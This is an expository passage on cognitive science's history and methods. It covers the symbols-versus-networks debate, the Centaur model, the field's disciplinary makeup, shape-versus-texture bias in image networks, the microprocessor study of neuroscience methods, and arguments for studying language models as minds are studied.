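Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument became somewhat less convincing once networks began to handle new combinations well. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested people and a network on an invented language in which, for example, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means that the preceding item appears three times. Someone who has seen "fep" used only with other words should be able to work out that "dax fep" means three red circles. People and the network each gave the right answer about four times in five.

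The network had no special mechanism for symbols. Lake and Baroni had trained it on a long series of small tasks, changing the meanings of the words each time, so it could not succeed by memorising what "dax" meant and had to work out the meaning from the examples in each task. This kind of training, called meta-learning, gives a network practice at learning. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as drawing exactly one circle for every word. But Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such answers in its training, so the shared mistakes are weaker evidence than the correct answers. The network also failed when the answers had to be longer than those it had practised.

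Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, conclude more broadly that the way people combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from few examples no longer shows that the steps and representations in their heads are symbolic. Psychologists had inferred symbolic thought from these abilities, but modern networks can do the same things. Even in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about two thirds of the generated sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

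Griffiths and colleagues still want to use symbolic descriptions at Marr's computational level, to describe the problem that a mind or network has to solve. They argue that both networks and people approximate logic and grammar without reproducing them exactly. For example, both people and language models judge the logic of an argument partly by how believable its conclusion is. A purely symbolic theory has to add something to explain this, whereas it is expected of a system that learns from experience.

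Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that they denied only that a network could behave systematically without implementing symbols, and that behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether it has implemented them. Griffiths and colleagues accept this, and call for research into what happens inside the networks. They also concede that these networks learned from material that symbolic systems produced, including language, mathematics and computer code. Networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data often fail to generalise systematically, so the right kind of training seems to matter as much as the design. Children learn language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions and perform much worse when limited to the amount a child receives.

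Smolensky's method is one way to look for symbols inside a network. McCoy (2025) hypothesizes that trained networks build tensor products without being designed to. In one example task, a network receives the numbers 16, 5 and 40 and must write them in reverse as "forty five sixteen", which requires tracking the position of each number. McCoy, Smolensky and two colleagues had tested the idea in 2019 on networks that copied or reversed lists of digits. When they replaced the networks' internal activity with sums of digit-and-position products, the networks' answers remained nearly perfect. In networks that encoded English sentences, a representation that ignored word order fitted almost as well as a structured one. Some networks seem to develop something like symbols when the task requires them, while others seem to work without them.

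### Centaur and the difference between prediction and explanation

McCloskey's objection came up again in 2025 with Centaur, a model of human choices by Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments on tasks such as gambling, memory and learning categories, and wrote them out as text. More than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices in these experiments. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, further to predict what each participant chose.

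The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen. The probability it assigned to the choice a person made was about 64 per cent, on a logarithmic average over the experiments. The figure was about 57 per cent for the specialised models psychologists had developed for particular tasks, and about 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also did well when the researchers gave a familiar task a new story or changed its structure. No earlier model had predicted human choices across so many tasks.

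Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues called Centaur a model without a theory. They tested it on tasks where a model of human thought should show human limits. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could recall 256. The test lies well outside Centaur's training data, so it does not undermine the predictions that Binz and colleagues reported, but it suggests that Centaur makes them without the kind of memory that shapes people's choices.

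Binz and colleagues had already written that turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition was a task for the future. They respond to the demand for an explanation by arguing that good predictions can help researchers find one. They demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated an explanation from the data, which was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This simple theory predicted the choices less well than Centaur did.

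The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple theory did not. In many of them, people had followed the most reliable expert even though the other product had more good ratings. A revised theory, in which people weigh both considerations, predicted the data about as well as Centaur and can be stated in a sentence. The researchers used Centaur to estimate how much of people's behaviour a good theory could predict, and they found the explanation by comparing its predictions with those of a simpler theory. This procedure worked on a task with few variables, but there may be no such short theory of how people hold a conversation.

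Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, give Centaur some credit for its breadth, because a model is less likely to match many different experiments by accident. But they agree that prediction alone is not explanation. A single model that matches human behaviour shows only that such a system is possible, so they recommend comparing several models that differ in one respect, such as design or training data, to find out which features a model needs to behave as people do.

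They also warn that the result can depend on how researchers translate a model's output into a human measure. For example, researchers might use the probability a language model assigns to a word to predict how long people will take to read it. Larger models are generally better at predicting text but not necessarily at predicting reading times, so a model can improve at its own task without becoming more like a human reader.

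Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, finds the same gap in the history of language technology. After the 1980s, engineers made steady progress largely by replacing linguists' rules, first with word statistics and then with neural networks. Popescu-Belis concludes that the resulting chatbots have not substantially deepened our understanding of how people process language, and that their creators seem to understand these systems less as the systems improve.

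## Whether the disciplines became one science, 1986–2020

Connectionists and defenders of symbols argued in the same journal and at the same annual meetings, but they disagreed about what a mental representation is, which raises the question of what they shared besides an interest in the mind. By 2019, some researchers had concluded that the disciplines the founders brought together in the 1970s had never become one science.

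### Multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary research

A multidisciplinary field draws on several disciplines that keep their own theories and methods, while an interdisciplinary field combines them into a coherent whole with a shared core of ideas. The psychologist Howard Gardner, who wrote an early history of cognitive science, similarly distinguished a weak version of the field, in which the disciplines cooperate, from a strong version, in which they blend into one.

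Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, gives an early example of cooperation. Fodor, a philosopher, worked with a psychologist and a linguist to study why some sentences are hard to understand. They took Chomsky's idea that a sentence has an underlying structure as well as a visible order of words, and turned it into a theory of how people process sentences. They tested the theory by asking people to paraphrase sentences or rebuild them from scrambled words. The study needed both linguistics and psychology, but none of the three had to be an expert in another's subject, and neither discipline had to change.

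### Departments and the first measurements

UC San Diego founded a department of cognitive science in 1986. *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society* (Schunn, Crowley and Okada, 1998) reports that ten years later there were at least 47 departments and institutes worldwide. The society's journal, *Cognitive Science*, widened its scope. Its subtitle at first named artificial intelligence, psychology and language, then added neuroscience and philosophy in the 1980s and anthropology and education in 1997.

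Schunn and colleagues examined 221 articles from three five-year periods between 1977 and 1995 to see whether the journal's contents matched its subtitle. They recorded the first author's department, the methods used and, for some of the years, the discipline of each work cited. Psychology and computer science accounted for most of the first authors in every period. Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, put psychology's share at about 35 per cent and computer science's at about 25 per cent.

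Schunn and colleagues found that almost every article had several influences if a discipline needed to supply only 5 per cent of the article's references to count as one. When the minimum was 25 per cent, slightly fewer than half did. For an article with 40 references, that raises the minimum from two works to ten.

The change in methods was clearer. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, the share of articles that combined psychological data with a computer simulation almost doubled, mostly because of simulations of previously published experiments. Mainstream psychology journals contained few simulations, and mainstream AI journals contained no experiments on people, so the work in *Cognitive Science* was unusual in both disciplines.

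Linguists never wrote more than 4 per cent of the articles in *Cognitive Science*, although the journal's authors cited linguistics fairly often. Schunn and colleagues found no references to *Cognitive Science* in three years of a leading linguistics journal.

They also sent a questionnaire to people presenting joint work at the society's 1995 meeting. About a third replied, and 57 per cent of the collaborations they described crossed disciplines. People in these mixed teams more often said that their colleagues proposed alternative hypotheses, but they did not rate their projects as more successful. Some complained that their colleagues' ideas were too different from their own.

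Schunn and colleagues judged that 30 to 50 per cent of the society's recent work was multidisciplinary and that the field was becoming a separate discipline. Later studies suggested that this trend had reversed. In *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2014) examined the works cited in the journal over three decades. They described an interdisciplinary space that formed in the 1980s, developed in the 1990s and returned to cognitive psychology in the 2000s.

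### What Núñez and colleagues found

*What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) made the most thorough case that the disciplines had failed to unite. Its four indicators were the departments of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science*, the journal's citation patterns, the training of cognitive science faculty, and the courses that students take.

For the first indicator, they recorded author affiliations for all 1,020 articles published since 2000. More than half were in psychology. Coltheart gives the other shares as 8.5 per cent for computer science, 7 per cent for neuroscience, 3 per cent for philosophy and 1 per cent for anthropology. Cognitive science departments and programmes accounted for less than 10 per cent. If the six founding disciplines had contributed equally, each would have had about 17 per cent.

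The second indicator was the journal's "citation environment", the journals that it cites or that cite it. Núñez and colleagues examined it for 2000, 2007 and 2014. Psychology journals dominated in all three years, neuroscience had a weak presence, and anthropology and philosophy journals were almost entirely missing. Over the period, the number of journals fell by 23 per cent, and computer science journals disappeared.

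The third indicator was the field in which cognitive science faculty had earned their doctorates. Many had trained in psychology and none in anthropology, but the mix varied greatly between departments. *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* (Schunn, 2019) notes that the department at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute leaned towards psychology, the one at Johns Hopkins towards linguistics and the one at Central European University towards neuroscience.

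For the fourth indicator, Núñez and colleagues compared curricula and found a "striking lack of curricular consensus". Two cognitive science graduates may have studied quite different things, whereas chemistry students can expect to learn much the same basic material at any university.

Núñez and colleagues concluded that the field had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field". They drew on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that a successful research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members share and protect while revising everything else. In their view, cognitive science had not produced such a core. The journal and university data point to somewhat different problems, since one discipline had taken over most of the journal, while the departments had no common pattern.

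### Whether one science had been the aim

Eleven commentaries appeared in the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*. In *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, Gentner (2019) denied that the founders had wanted a single theory. When she asked two of them, Donald Norman replied that he had never expected a single coherent view of cognition, because the field extends from nerve cells to metaphor and culture. Allan Collins said he had not thought about the question. He and his colleagues had noticed that AI, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues, and wanted a journal for discussing them.

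Two people gave these recollections forty years later, after Gentner had sent them the critical article along with her question. However, the written record from the time supports them. Abburu and Mukherjee quote Collins's piece in the first issue, in which he complained that existing journals were "fragmented along old disciplinary lines" and left researchers with no common place to talk. The journal's subtitle described it as multidisciplinary from the start.

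Others hoped the disciplines would become one science, including Longuet-Higgins when he suggested the singular "cognitive science". Goel (2019) writes in *A Cognitive Reformation* that the field began as multidisciplinary and aimed to become interdisciplinary. The founders probably never agreed on that goal, just as they never agreed on whether the field was about human minds or intelligence in general.

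Gentner also thinks a single theory would have done harm. The field's early theories were symbolic, and if cognitive scientists had settled on them, they might have shut out connectionism. She compares the disciplines to people who speak different languages and meet to solve a common problem. They are unlikely to invent a new language, but each can learn one or two of the others' languages.

She accepts that psychology has become too dominant. In her own earlier count, psychologists wrote about a quarter of the journal's papers in 1978 and over half in 2008, and she joked that they would have conquered the field by 2038. She also cites later figures. *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science* (Cooper, 2019) used the subjects that authors chose when submitting papers, which could be more than one per paper. Psychology's share of submissions fell from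 78 per cent in the mid-2000s to 71 per cent in the late 2010s, so its growth may have stopped. But the share for AI and computer science fell from 25 to 12 per cent. This drop is more worrying than psychology's lead, because writing a theory as a program had been one of the field's main ways of making it precise.

### Whether the measurements were fair

In *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) reject the criteria altogether, arguing that they do not reflect the nature of the field, which the group considers thriving in research and education. Cooper objects more specifically that Lakatos's standard is wrong for judging an entire discipline.

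Schunn shows why that standard may be too strict. Psychologists have studied forgetting since the 1880s and still disagree about whether memories mainly decay or mainly interfere with one another. If a discipline has to agree on its foundations, cognitive psychology fails too. He also sees an advantage in varied departments, because if they all relied on neuroscience, a cut in its funding would damage them all.

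Schunn also objects to the statistical method. Núñez and colleagues grouped the most similar journals first and then joined those groups to form trees. Each journal appears on only one branch of a tree, so a journal that drew equally on psychology and linguistics would still be placed with one or the other. Even so, the three main cognitive science journals formed an increasingly distinct group in these trees, which suggests that psychology had not entirely absorbed them. The objection does not affect the counts of authors' departments, and Schunn accepts that the disciplines are badly out of balance.

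Coltheart doubts that authors' departments reveal much, since Fodor and his colleagues would have written the same paper if all three had worked in a psychology department. Among authors who submitted papers to the journal in 2020 and 2021, about 44 per cent assigned their work to one subject and about 41 per cent to two or more. The second figure falls within the range that Schunn and colleagues estimated for the 1990s, although they measured it differently. So psychologists may have taken a larger share of the journal without making its articles less interdisciplinary.

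Studies of the articles' contents disagree. Abburu and Mukherjee found that two cognitive science journals and two general psychology journals shared eight of their ten most common keywords from 2012 to 2022. Only "computational modelling" and "language acquisition" were unique to the cognitive science list. Alaşehir, in *Bilişsel Bilimde Disiplinlerarasılık*, compared whole texts by computer and found that cognitive science engaged in a balanced way with psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Both results could be right, since a paper can share its topic with psychology and take some of its ideas from other fields.

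Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, argues that the journal *Cognitive Science* gives too narrow a picture of the field. She examined *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which publishes groups of articles on chosen themes. Of its 442 themed contributions up to 2018, 55 (12 per cent) dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. This is much more than anthropology's 1 per cent of affiliations in *Cognitive Science*, but affiliation is a different measure from subject or method. The editors of *Topics* also look for work from outside the mainstream, and some of the 55 contributions were about whether anthropology belongs in cognitive science. Bender has shown that the society welcomes other disciplines, but her figures are weaker evidence of how much those disciplines contribute without an invitation.

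Núñez and colleagues answered their critics in *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin’* (2020). They called the distinction between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work crucial to their argument. Cognitive science, they said, had begun as multidisciplinary and stayed that way, and it still had no coherent conceptual core or consistent curriculum. Gentner would accept most of this description but disagrees with them about whether a field that has brought its disciplines into contact should also be expected to unite them. The data cannot settle that disagreement, but they undermine any claim that the disciplines already share a theory.

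### Why anthropology dropped away

Anthropology was one of the six disciplines in the Sloan committee's hexagon, but anthropologists have since become so rare in cognitive science that Boden called anthropology the "missing discipline".

One reason is that there are few anthropologists. Bender notes that the American Anthropological Association has about 10,000 members, most of whom do not study cognition, while the American Psychological Association has over 118,000. Cognitive anthropology has never had much influence on the rest of its discipline, so a young anthropologist has little to gain professionally from joining cognitive scientists. The Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting is also too expensive for most anthropologists and comes at an inconvenient time of year.

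Anthropologists are also hard to count. Those who study cognition often work in other departments, as Bender does, and many publish in books or in journals outside anthropology. In 2008, *Cognitive Science* published a study by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris of how people in rural Madagascar understand death and the life of their ancestors. More than half of its 51 references were to anthropological work, but only two of those had appeared in anthropology journals, so a measure based on journals would show little of the discipline's influence on the article.

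Some anthropological ideas have become so familiar that few people remember their origin. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist by training, studied how a ship's crew uses charts and instruments to work out the ship's position together, and argued that the whole group carries out the computation. Cognitive scientists now call this distributed cognition, and they can use the idea without citing an anthropologist. Bender concedes that anthropology still has a much smaller part in cognitive science than most of the other disciplines.

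### What other researchers can borrow

Cognitive science offers a collection of methods, each with its own assumptions. In his timing experiments, Sternberg assumed that extra mental steps take extra time. Linguists who collect judgements about sentences assume that these judgements reflect what speakers know about their language. When Hinton and Shallice damaged a network to study a reading disorder, they assumed that the network resembled the human reading system in the relevant respects. Because no agreed theory connects these methods, researchers have to defend each assumption separately when they study machines instead of people.

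Cognitive scientists also disagree about whether explaining a machine is part of their job. Coltheart imagines a team that uses linguistics to build a better text predictor for mobile phones. He would not call this cognitive science, because it need not reveal anything about how people read. Collins similarly warned authors in 1977 that the editors of the journal *Cognitive Science* would be biased against descriptions of intelligent systems that gave no insight into human processing.

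Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, want to widen the field to cover intelligence in humans, animals and machines, and in the abstract, which would make AI as central as cognitive psychology. They think this would give cognitive science a purpose of its own, since its present goal of understanding the human mind is nearly the same as cognitive psychology's. They would also judge a theory partly by whether a machine that uses it can do the task. A formula that accurately predicts how long a person takes to move a pointer to a target, for example, would fall short on this test because a machine could not use it to move the pointer.

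## Psychology and neuroscience methods tried on deep networks, 2012–2022

Computer scientists were building neural networks that badly needed explaining while cognitive scientists debated whether this was part of their job. From 2012 onwards, "deep" networks, which have many layers, overtook other programs at recognising objects in photographs. The main contest used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, report that 29 of the 38 teams in the final contest, held in 2017, exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, which matched or surpassed human performance.

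Most of these were convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so they can detect an edge wherever it occurs. Experiments of the kind psychologists use on people showed that many experts had been at least partly wrong about how these networks recognised objects. The experts had believed that the networks relied on shapes, which successive layers built up from edges, and this explanation was plausible and had some evidence behind it.

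### The test for children's shape bias

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind pointed out in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that psychologists had long experience with another opaque system, the human mind. They borrowed an experiment on how children learn words.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" in an unknown language as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "animal", "white thing" or "undetached parts of a rabbit", and the linguist cannot tell which from a single example. Psychologists proposed that children have biases that rule out most possible meanings. One is the shape bias, which Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones studied in 1988. Children who learn the name of a new object tend to apply it to other objects of the same shape, rather than to objects of the same colour,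 size or texture.

Ritter and colleagues tested whether Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, would match an object with another of the same shape or one of the same colour. They used sets of three pictures, such as a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings). For each picture they took the list of numbers that Inception's last layer receives, and they counted whichever object's list was closer to the silver fork's as the network's choice. If the lists were (2, 1) for the silver fork, (2, 3) for the black fork and (5, 1) for the capo, the distances from the silver fork would be 2 and 3, so the network would have chosen by shape.

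Inception chose by shape 68 per cent of the time on pictures from research with children and 97 per cent of the time on pictures the team found online. A network that relied equally on shape and colour would score about 50 per cent. The first set contained only ten trios of objects, each shown on five backgrounds, so the 68 per cent is a rough estimate.

The team then trained 15 Inception networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks classified photographs almost equally well, but the strength of their shape bias varied from one to another and rose and fell during training, which a test of accuracy would not have shown. The strength of this bias could matter to someone building a program to sort fruit, for which colour is often more useful than shape. A second network that received its input from Inception had about the same bias, so anyone who builds on an existing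 network may carry over its biases without knowing it.

### The cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared shape with texture instead of colour. They first showed people and networks silhouettes and outline drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but the networks had learned from photographs and might have failed only because such images were unfamiliar.

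The researchers therefore used a computer program to make pictures that looked more like photographs but contained conflicting cues. Each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people each sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories after seeing each one very briefly. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks classified the same pictures.

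| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, which were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise. The difference between people and networks is still very large. ResNet-50's first answer for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

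This is compatible with the earlier result, even though GoogLeNet belongs to the same family as Inception, because a network can rely more on texture than on shape and more on shape than on colour. Ritter and colleagues had compared only shape and colour. Such an experiment can rank only the cues that the experimenter thought to include, and because people usually favour shape, it was easy to assume that a network with a shape bias recognised objects as people do.

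Networks rely on texture partly because it is nearly enough to do well on ImageNet. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had built a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of an object. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70 per cent of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made the original texture useless as a clue. On these pictures, a network limited to small patches scored only 10 per cent.

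Training a ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures raised the share of its answers that matched the shape from 22 to 81 per cent. The network also handled most kinds of visual distortion better, though not blur. The design was the same, so the original network's reliance on texture must have come largely from its training pictures. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that distorting the colours of the training pictures or blurring them also makes networks rely more on shape.

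Later experiments suggest that training may not fully remove the difference between networks and people. Bowers and colleagues describe a study in which Gaurav Malhotra and others took a network that had learned to rely on shape and taught it to classify new figures. Either a figure's shape or another feature, such as the colour of one segment, was enough to identify its category. People relied strongly on shape, but the network relied on the other feature, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers. So a network that uses shape for one set of pictures may not do so for another. Researchers are still looking for ways to measure and strengthen the shape bias, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

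### Testing neuroscience methods on a known chip

Behavioural experiments can show which cue a network uses without showing how. Ritter and colleagues suggested combining these experiments with neuroscience methods, such as removing units to see what changes. But Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had just given a reason for caution. They applied common neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers already understood completely, which let them check the results.

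The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and their connections. The map made it possible to simulate the chip accurately enough to run the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example by adding two stored numbers) and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to a description like this.

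Neuroscientists often study what an animal or a patient can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of about as many others made no difference. Disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. Each of these 186 contributes to some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that only one game happened to need while starting up, but someone who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that it contained "Donkey Kong transistors".

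Recordings were misleading too. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a particular brightness. The five that Jonas and Kording present as examples had no direct role in setting the dot's brightness, though neuroscientists might take the same pattern in a brain cell as a sign that the cell represents brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like a brain's, but they were by-products of the chip's work.

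Some methods did find real features of the chip. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six combined signals, some of these followed the clock that keeps the chip's parts in step, and another followed the chip's switching between reading and writing memory. But they identified these by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain. With another method, the researchers looked for regions whose past activity helps to predict activity elsewhere. They correctly found that the chip's registers (small stores for numbers) affect its accumulator (where results collect), but missed the influence in the other direction.

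Jonas and Kording thought that damaging the chip would have been more informative if they could have made it repeat a single operation, such as addition. A better theory would have helped even more, because someone who expects to find an adding circuit can look for one. Hinton and Shallice, who damaged a network to study a reading disorder, learned more from the damage because they could explain how the network settled on a word's meaning. A chip differs in many ways from a brain or a trained network, so the same methods may work better on brains and trained networks. But the study shows that these methods can produce convincing but wrong results, and the same risk applies to later research on circuits inside language models.

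### Machine behaviour

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues from fields including economics, anthropology and evolutionary biology proposed a wider science of machines. They argued that understanding how AI systems behave requires insights from across the sciences as well as from computer science. Quanta Magazine (2019) reports that the idea came to Rahwan after he wondered why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms.

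The proposal uses the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour, which concern its mechanism, development, function and evolutionary history. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* explains that machines also have mechanisms that produce behaviour, develop by taking in information from their environment, and become more or less common because of what they do.

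The cat with elephant skin shows how the questions differ. To explain the mechanism, a researcher would identify the units and weights that lead from the picture to the answer "elephant". The experiment with repainted photographs was about development, since it traced the reliance on texture to the training pictures. A question about function would be whether networks that rely on texture spread because engineers adopt them for their high contest scores. Evolutionary history would include what a network inherited from earlier ones, such as the shape bias that Ritter's second network acquired from Inception. The comparison with biology is loosest here, because engineers can put part of one network into an otherwise unrelated one.

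These questions help researchers see which part of an explanation is missing, but not how to find it. They are also not enough to determine when a difference in behaviour between a person and a machine reflects a difference in ability.

### Fair comparisons between people and machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers overlooked Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance when they took a network's mistakes as proof that it lacked an ability. Developmental psychologists had learned not to make this inference about babies. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may have poor control of their hands. In experiments, they stare longer at an object that appears to float, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

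Networks make some of their strangest mistakes on patterns that look meaningless to people. A network may confidently classify a picture of black, white and grey bars on a swirling background as a crossword puzzle. A person would not call it that, but a person can use any words, whereas the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose between labels too, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Part of the apparent difference between people and networks had come from how each could answer. Bowers and colleagues reply that, in more careful experiments, people and networks did not process such pictures in a similar way.

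Firestone applies the same reasoning to shape and texture. He takes the retrained ResNet-50 to show that networks could classify by shape all along but had no need to until their training required it. This seems too generous to the original network. Its top five guesses included the right category for only 16 per cent of the repainted pictures, compared with 79 per cent for the retrained one. ResNet-50 could learn to use shape, but the original trained version seems mostly to have lacked the ability. Firestone says that English speakers who know no Mandarin lack the competence to understand it, and they would still lack it even if they could learn it later.

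Fair comparisons can also confirm that a difference between people and networks is real. Junkyung Kim and colleagues tested nine convolutional networks on whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all of them performed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed about six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Because the pictures were simple and people and networks chose between the same two answers, Firestone concludes that the failure reflected a genuine limitation of those networks.

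### Whether good predictions show a similar mechanism

Meanwhile, many neuroscientists described deep networks as the best available models of human vision. Part of their evidence came from Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict human and monkey behaviour and recordings from monkeys' brains. Bowers and colleagues, several of whom had run experiments on networks, objected that good prediction does not show that two systems work the same way. Their example is a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly although the mechanisms have almost nothing in common. In Pylyshyn's terms, the clocks are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

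The same thing can happen with brain recordings. One common method measures how differently a brain responds to each pair of pictures, does the same for a network, and checks whether the two sets of differences match. Suppose a monkey's brain responses differ by 1 between a cat and a dog, by 4 between a cat and a car, and by 5 between a dog and a car. Now suppose a network responds only to the position of a small coloured patch in each picture. If the patch is at position 2 for cats, 1 for dogs and 6 for cars, the network's differences are also 1, 4 and 5, so it matches the brain perfectly even though it has no information about what the animals or the car look like.

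Marin Dujmović and colleagues did something close to this with real recordings. They trained a network on photographs in which a patch of pixels indicated the category. When they placed the patches so that the distances between them followed the differences in the monkeys' brain responses, the network matched the recordings as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. A high score is therefore compatible with a mechanism quite unlike the brain's, though this does not show that other networks get their scores in the same way.

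Bowers and colleagues recommend experiments that change one feature of a picture at a time, as experiments with cue-conflict pictures do. Brain-Score averages over such changes, so its ranking does not show whether a network relies on shape or texture. Bowers and colleagues also argue that the ranking excludes older psychological theories that explain many experimental findings but cannot take a photograph as input.

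Supporters of Brain-Score disagree with them on this last point. *Let's move forward* (2023) replies that models of vision must be able to process actual images and that researchers need a common way to compare them. It argues that the critics dispute the leading models without producing alternatives, and describes plans to add more comparisons with people to the ranking. More comparisons would make it harder for a network to score well by accident, but explaining the score would still require experiments.

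Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, answer that a network's failure counts against that model and not against neural networks in general. Researchers can use networks to express many hypotheses about vision, and each failure can help them choose the next hypothesis. This is a good defence of continuing to build such models, and it is compatible with the criticism that a high score does not show how a model works.

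Evidence is mixed on whether larger networks and more training data make machine vision more like people's. According to Bowers and colleagues, networks trained on far more pictures, such as OpenAI's CLIP with 400 million, make mistakes that are more like people's, though a substantial gap remains. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, found that networks' visual strategies were becoming less like people's as the networks grew larger and more accurate. They think better training data and learning methods could reverse this.

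## The argument for explaining language models as minds are explained, 2020–2026

The methods of psychology and neuroscience had a mixed record on image networks and a computer chip, but Ku and colleagues make the case for applying both to language models. They do not set it out as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Nobody can tell how a trained language model works by reading its weights, just as nobody can tell how a person thinks by looking at their brain.
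2. The methods of cognitive science need only behaviour to observe, an idea of what the system is for, and ways of intervening in it. Researchers have all of these for language models.
3. The explanations that these methods produce do not depend on what the system is made of.
4. Therefore the methods of cognitive science can explain language models.

The argument does not depend on whether language models have human-like abilities or only match shallow patterns, a dispute described in Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). If a model does work by shallow pattern matching, good experiments should be able to show which patterns it matches.

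### Whether the premises hold

Some people reject the first premise. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes a family of views on which the design of language models already explains their behaviour fully, without mentioning beliefs or goals. Lillicrap and Kording argued, however, that knowing a network's design, as engineers do, does not explain how the trained network works. The premise is therefore sound as a claim about the steps a model goes through, but it would be too strong as a claim about everything a model does, because the training task alone predicts some surprising mistakes.

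The second premise is true of the logic of the methods but less so of the procedures, some of which need substitutes that researchers must justify individually. Sternberg's timing method, for example, does not transfer directly, because a typical language model passes each token through the same number of layers however hard the question is, so the time per token reveals little. With reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, researchers can count tokens instead. When Ku and colleagues adapted a test of people's unconscious associations, they replaced reaction times with the model's choice of words.

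Multiple realisability supports the third premise, and the same weights can run on different makes of chip. However, a method can work on a new system even when the concepts usually used with it do not fit. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several forms of understanding in language models but concludes that these differ radically from human understanding, and recommends developing concepts that fit them. So words such as "memory" and "belief" might describe a model badly even if the experiments were sound.

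The argument does not require language models to resemble people. In *Are language models models?*, Resnik uses Marr's levels to attack the claim that language models can serve as models of human cognition. Resnik considers the claim plainly false at the level of physical parts, poorly motivated at the level of steps and representations, and problematic even at the level of the problem being solved. Resnik could be right about all three without affecting the argument of Ku and colleagues, who want to explain the models themselves.

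Even if the premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. Jonas and Kording could observe their chip's behaviour, knew its purpose and could disable any part of it, yet several of the methods failed. The premises support the weaker conclusion that the methods are worth trying on language models and that researchers need a way to check the results.

### Where language models are easier to study, and where they are harder

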